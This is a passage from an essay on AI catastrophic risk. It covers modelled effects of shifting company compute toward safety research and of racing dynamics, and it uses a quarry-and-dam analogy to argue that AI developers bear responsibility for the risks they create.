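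His model also shows a weakness in judging companies by their safety spending. If every company had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the companies would respond by racing faster. With the same safety share under a common speed rule, the risk would be 4%. The model probably exaggerates this effect, because its companies earn nothing from customers and so lose nothing by taking computing power from them. Even so, companies could meet a demanding spending target while continuing a very dangerous race.

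### Moving computing power to safety

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks how much a single company could improve safety by dividing its computing power differently. At the start, the company devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. The takeoff period again lasts 18 months, and the company's total computing power doubles every six months.

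Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. At the starting level, a year of it would cut the danger at each later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. Extra computing power speeds up this learning, but with diminishing returns. If s is safety's share of computing power, the speed of learning relative to the start is

½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Half of the learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example when researchers study models already in use. Tripling safety's share of computing power from 5% to 15% therefore speeds up learning by only about 37%.

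A regulator then takes computing power from customers and gives it to safety. It can't reduce customers' services over the takeoff period by more than 11.5%, or delay any advance in capability by more than a year. Within these limits, a constant share for safety can be at most 14.8%, which reduces the risk from 75% to 58%. A better plan with the same loss to customers starts by giving safety more than a third of all computing power, then cuts its share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This reduces the risk to 51%, because knowledge gained earlier protects against more of the danger. If the starting risk is 25%, a plan of this kind reduces it to 14%.

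The next table shows what larger sacrifices would achieve. The last column gives a range because the result depends on how much computing power customers could use once capability research was finished.

| Customer services given up | Risk if only customers pay | Risk if the company can also slow its research |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51% | 50–51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 28–34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 14.5–21% |

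The first 11.5% removes 24 percentage points of risk, while the last 34.6% removes only 6 more if customers pay for all of it. Slowing capability research becomes much more valuable at that stage.

The plan in the second row would appeal to a company that fears its rivals, because capability research keeps its 50% share and every advance arrives on its original date. An executive therefore can't object that rivals would reach a new capability first. She could still object that the company would lose customers and revenue to those rivals, which is a serious business problem but a weaker reason for accepting a risk of catastrophe. Gan estimates that customers would lose about two months of average service.

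These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which also supplied the judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces the same reduction. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well, and someone who doubts this would expect a much smaller benefit from the pause. The model also covers only one company and leaves out its rivals' reactions.

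Gan cites Anthropic's figure that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety during one week of 2026. His starting split gives safety 5 of the 55 units that go to research, or about 9%. That week may not be typical, and Anthropic may define safety research differently than he does. But someone who believes in a 25% risk and accepts Gan's assumptions would need a very good reason not to devote much more to safety, at least by the time the takeoff period begins.

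### Responsibility for a risk one creates

An AI company can't use the distinction between doing and allowing harm to excuse neglecting the dangers of its own systems, because if one of those systems killed people, the company would have helped to cause their deaths. Opponents of abortion, by contrast, can use the distinction to explain why they put abortion ahead of natural embryo loss, since nobody causes the natural deaths.

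The dam example included a quarry company that blasts too close to the dam and accounts for 50 of the 500 expected deaths. The council may compare the dam with other dangers and spend its money where it will save the most lives, but the quarry company can't justify its blasting by paying for a safer road junction, even if the junction would save 60 people. It also can't excuse itself by pointing out that the ageing concrete is more dangerous.

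Low tractability also has opposite consequences for the council and the quarry company. If no affordable repair would work, the council has a good reason to spend money elsewhere, but if nobody knows how to blast safely, the company has a reason to stop blasting. Jones found that society should sometimes spend nothing on reducing the risk from AI, because the spending would achieve too little. A developer can't use that result to justify both neglecting safety research and continuing to build, because the less it thinks safety research can achieve, the stronger its reason not to create the danger.

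A developer may reply that its rivals would create the danger anyway. Suppose a quarry's blasting threatens a dam, and a second quarry would do the same blasting if the first one stopped. Stopping would then make little difference to the people below the dam, but most people would still hold the first quarry responsible for what its own explosives did.

The two-company game shows another problem with this reply. While both companies race, either can truthfully say that slowing alone would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. But if both slowed and the risk fell to 5%, together they would reduce it by 15 points. If each accepts responsibility only for its one point, nobody is responsible for the other 13. Each company is therefore responsible for more than the small reduction it could achieve alone, and should at least try seriously to get the other to slow down too.

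The reply is stronger if the developer's participation reduces the total danger. Firefighters sometimes burn a strip of land to stop a larger fire, and people accept the damage because the larger fire is real and the firefighters have the authority to act. AI developers, by contrast, gave themselves the task and profit from it. They also helped start the race that they now say makes their participation necessary.

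Amodei's appeal to the benefits of AI has to meet the same standard. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and AI might save many people in that position. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences can weigh those lives directly against the risk of catastrophe. But anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die has to give extra weight to the deaths AI might cause. People accept some risks from others, such as other drivers, when the danger is small and the law controls it. A 10% chance of killing everyone is not small, and the people who would die have not agreed to it.
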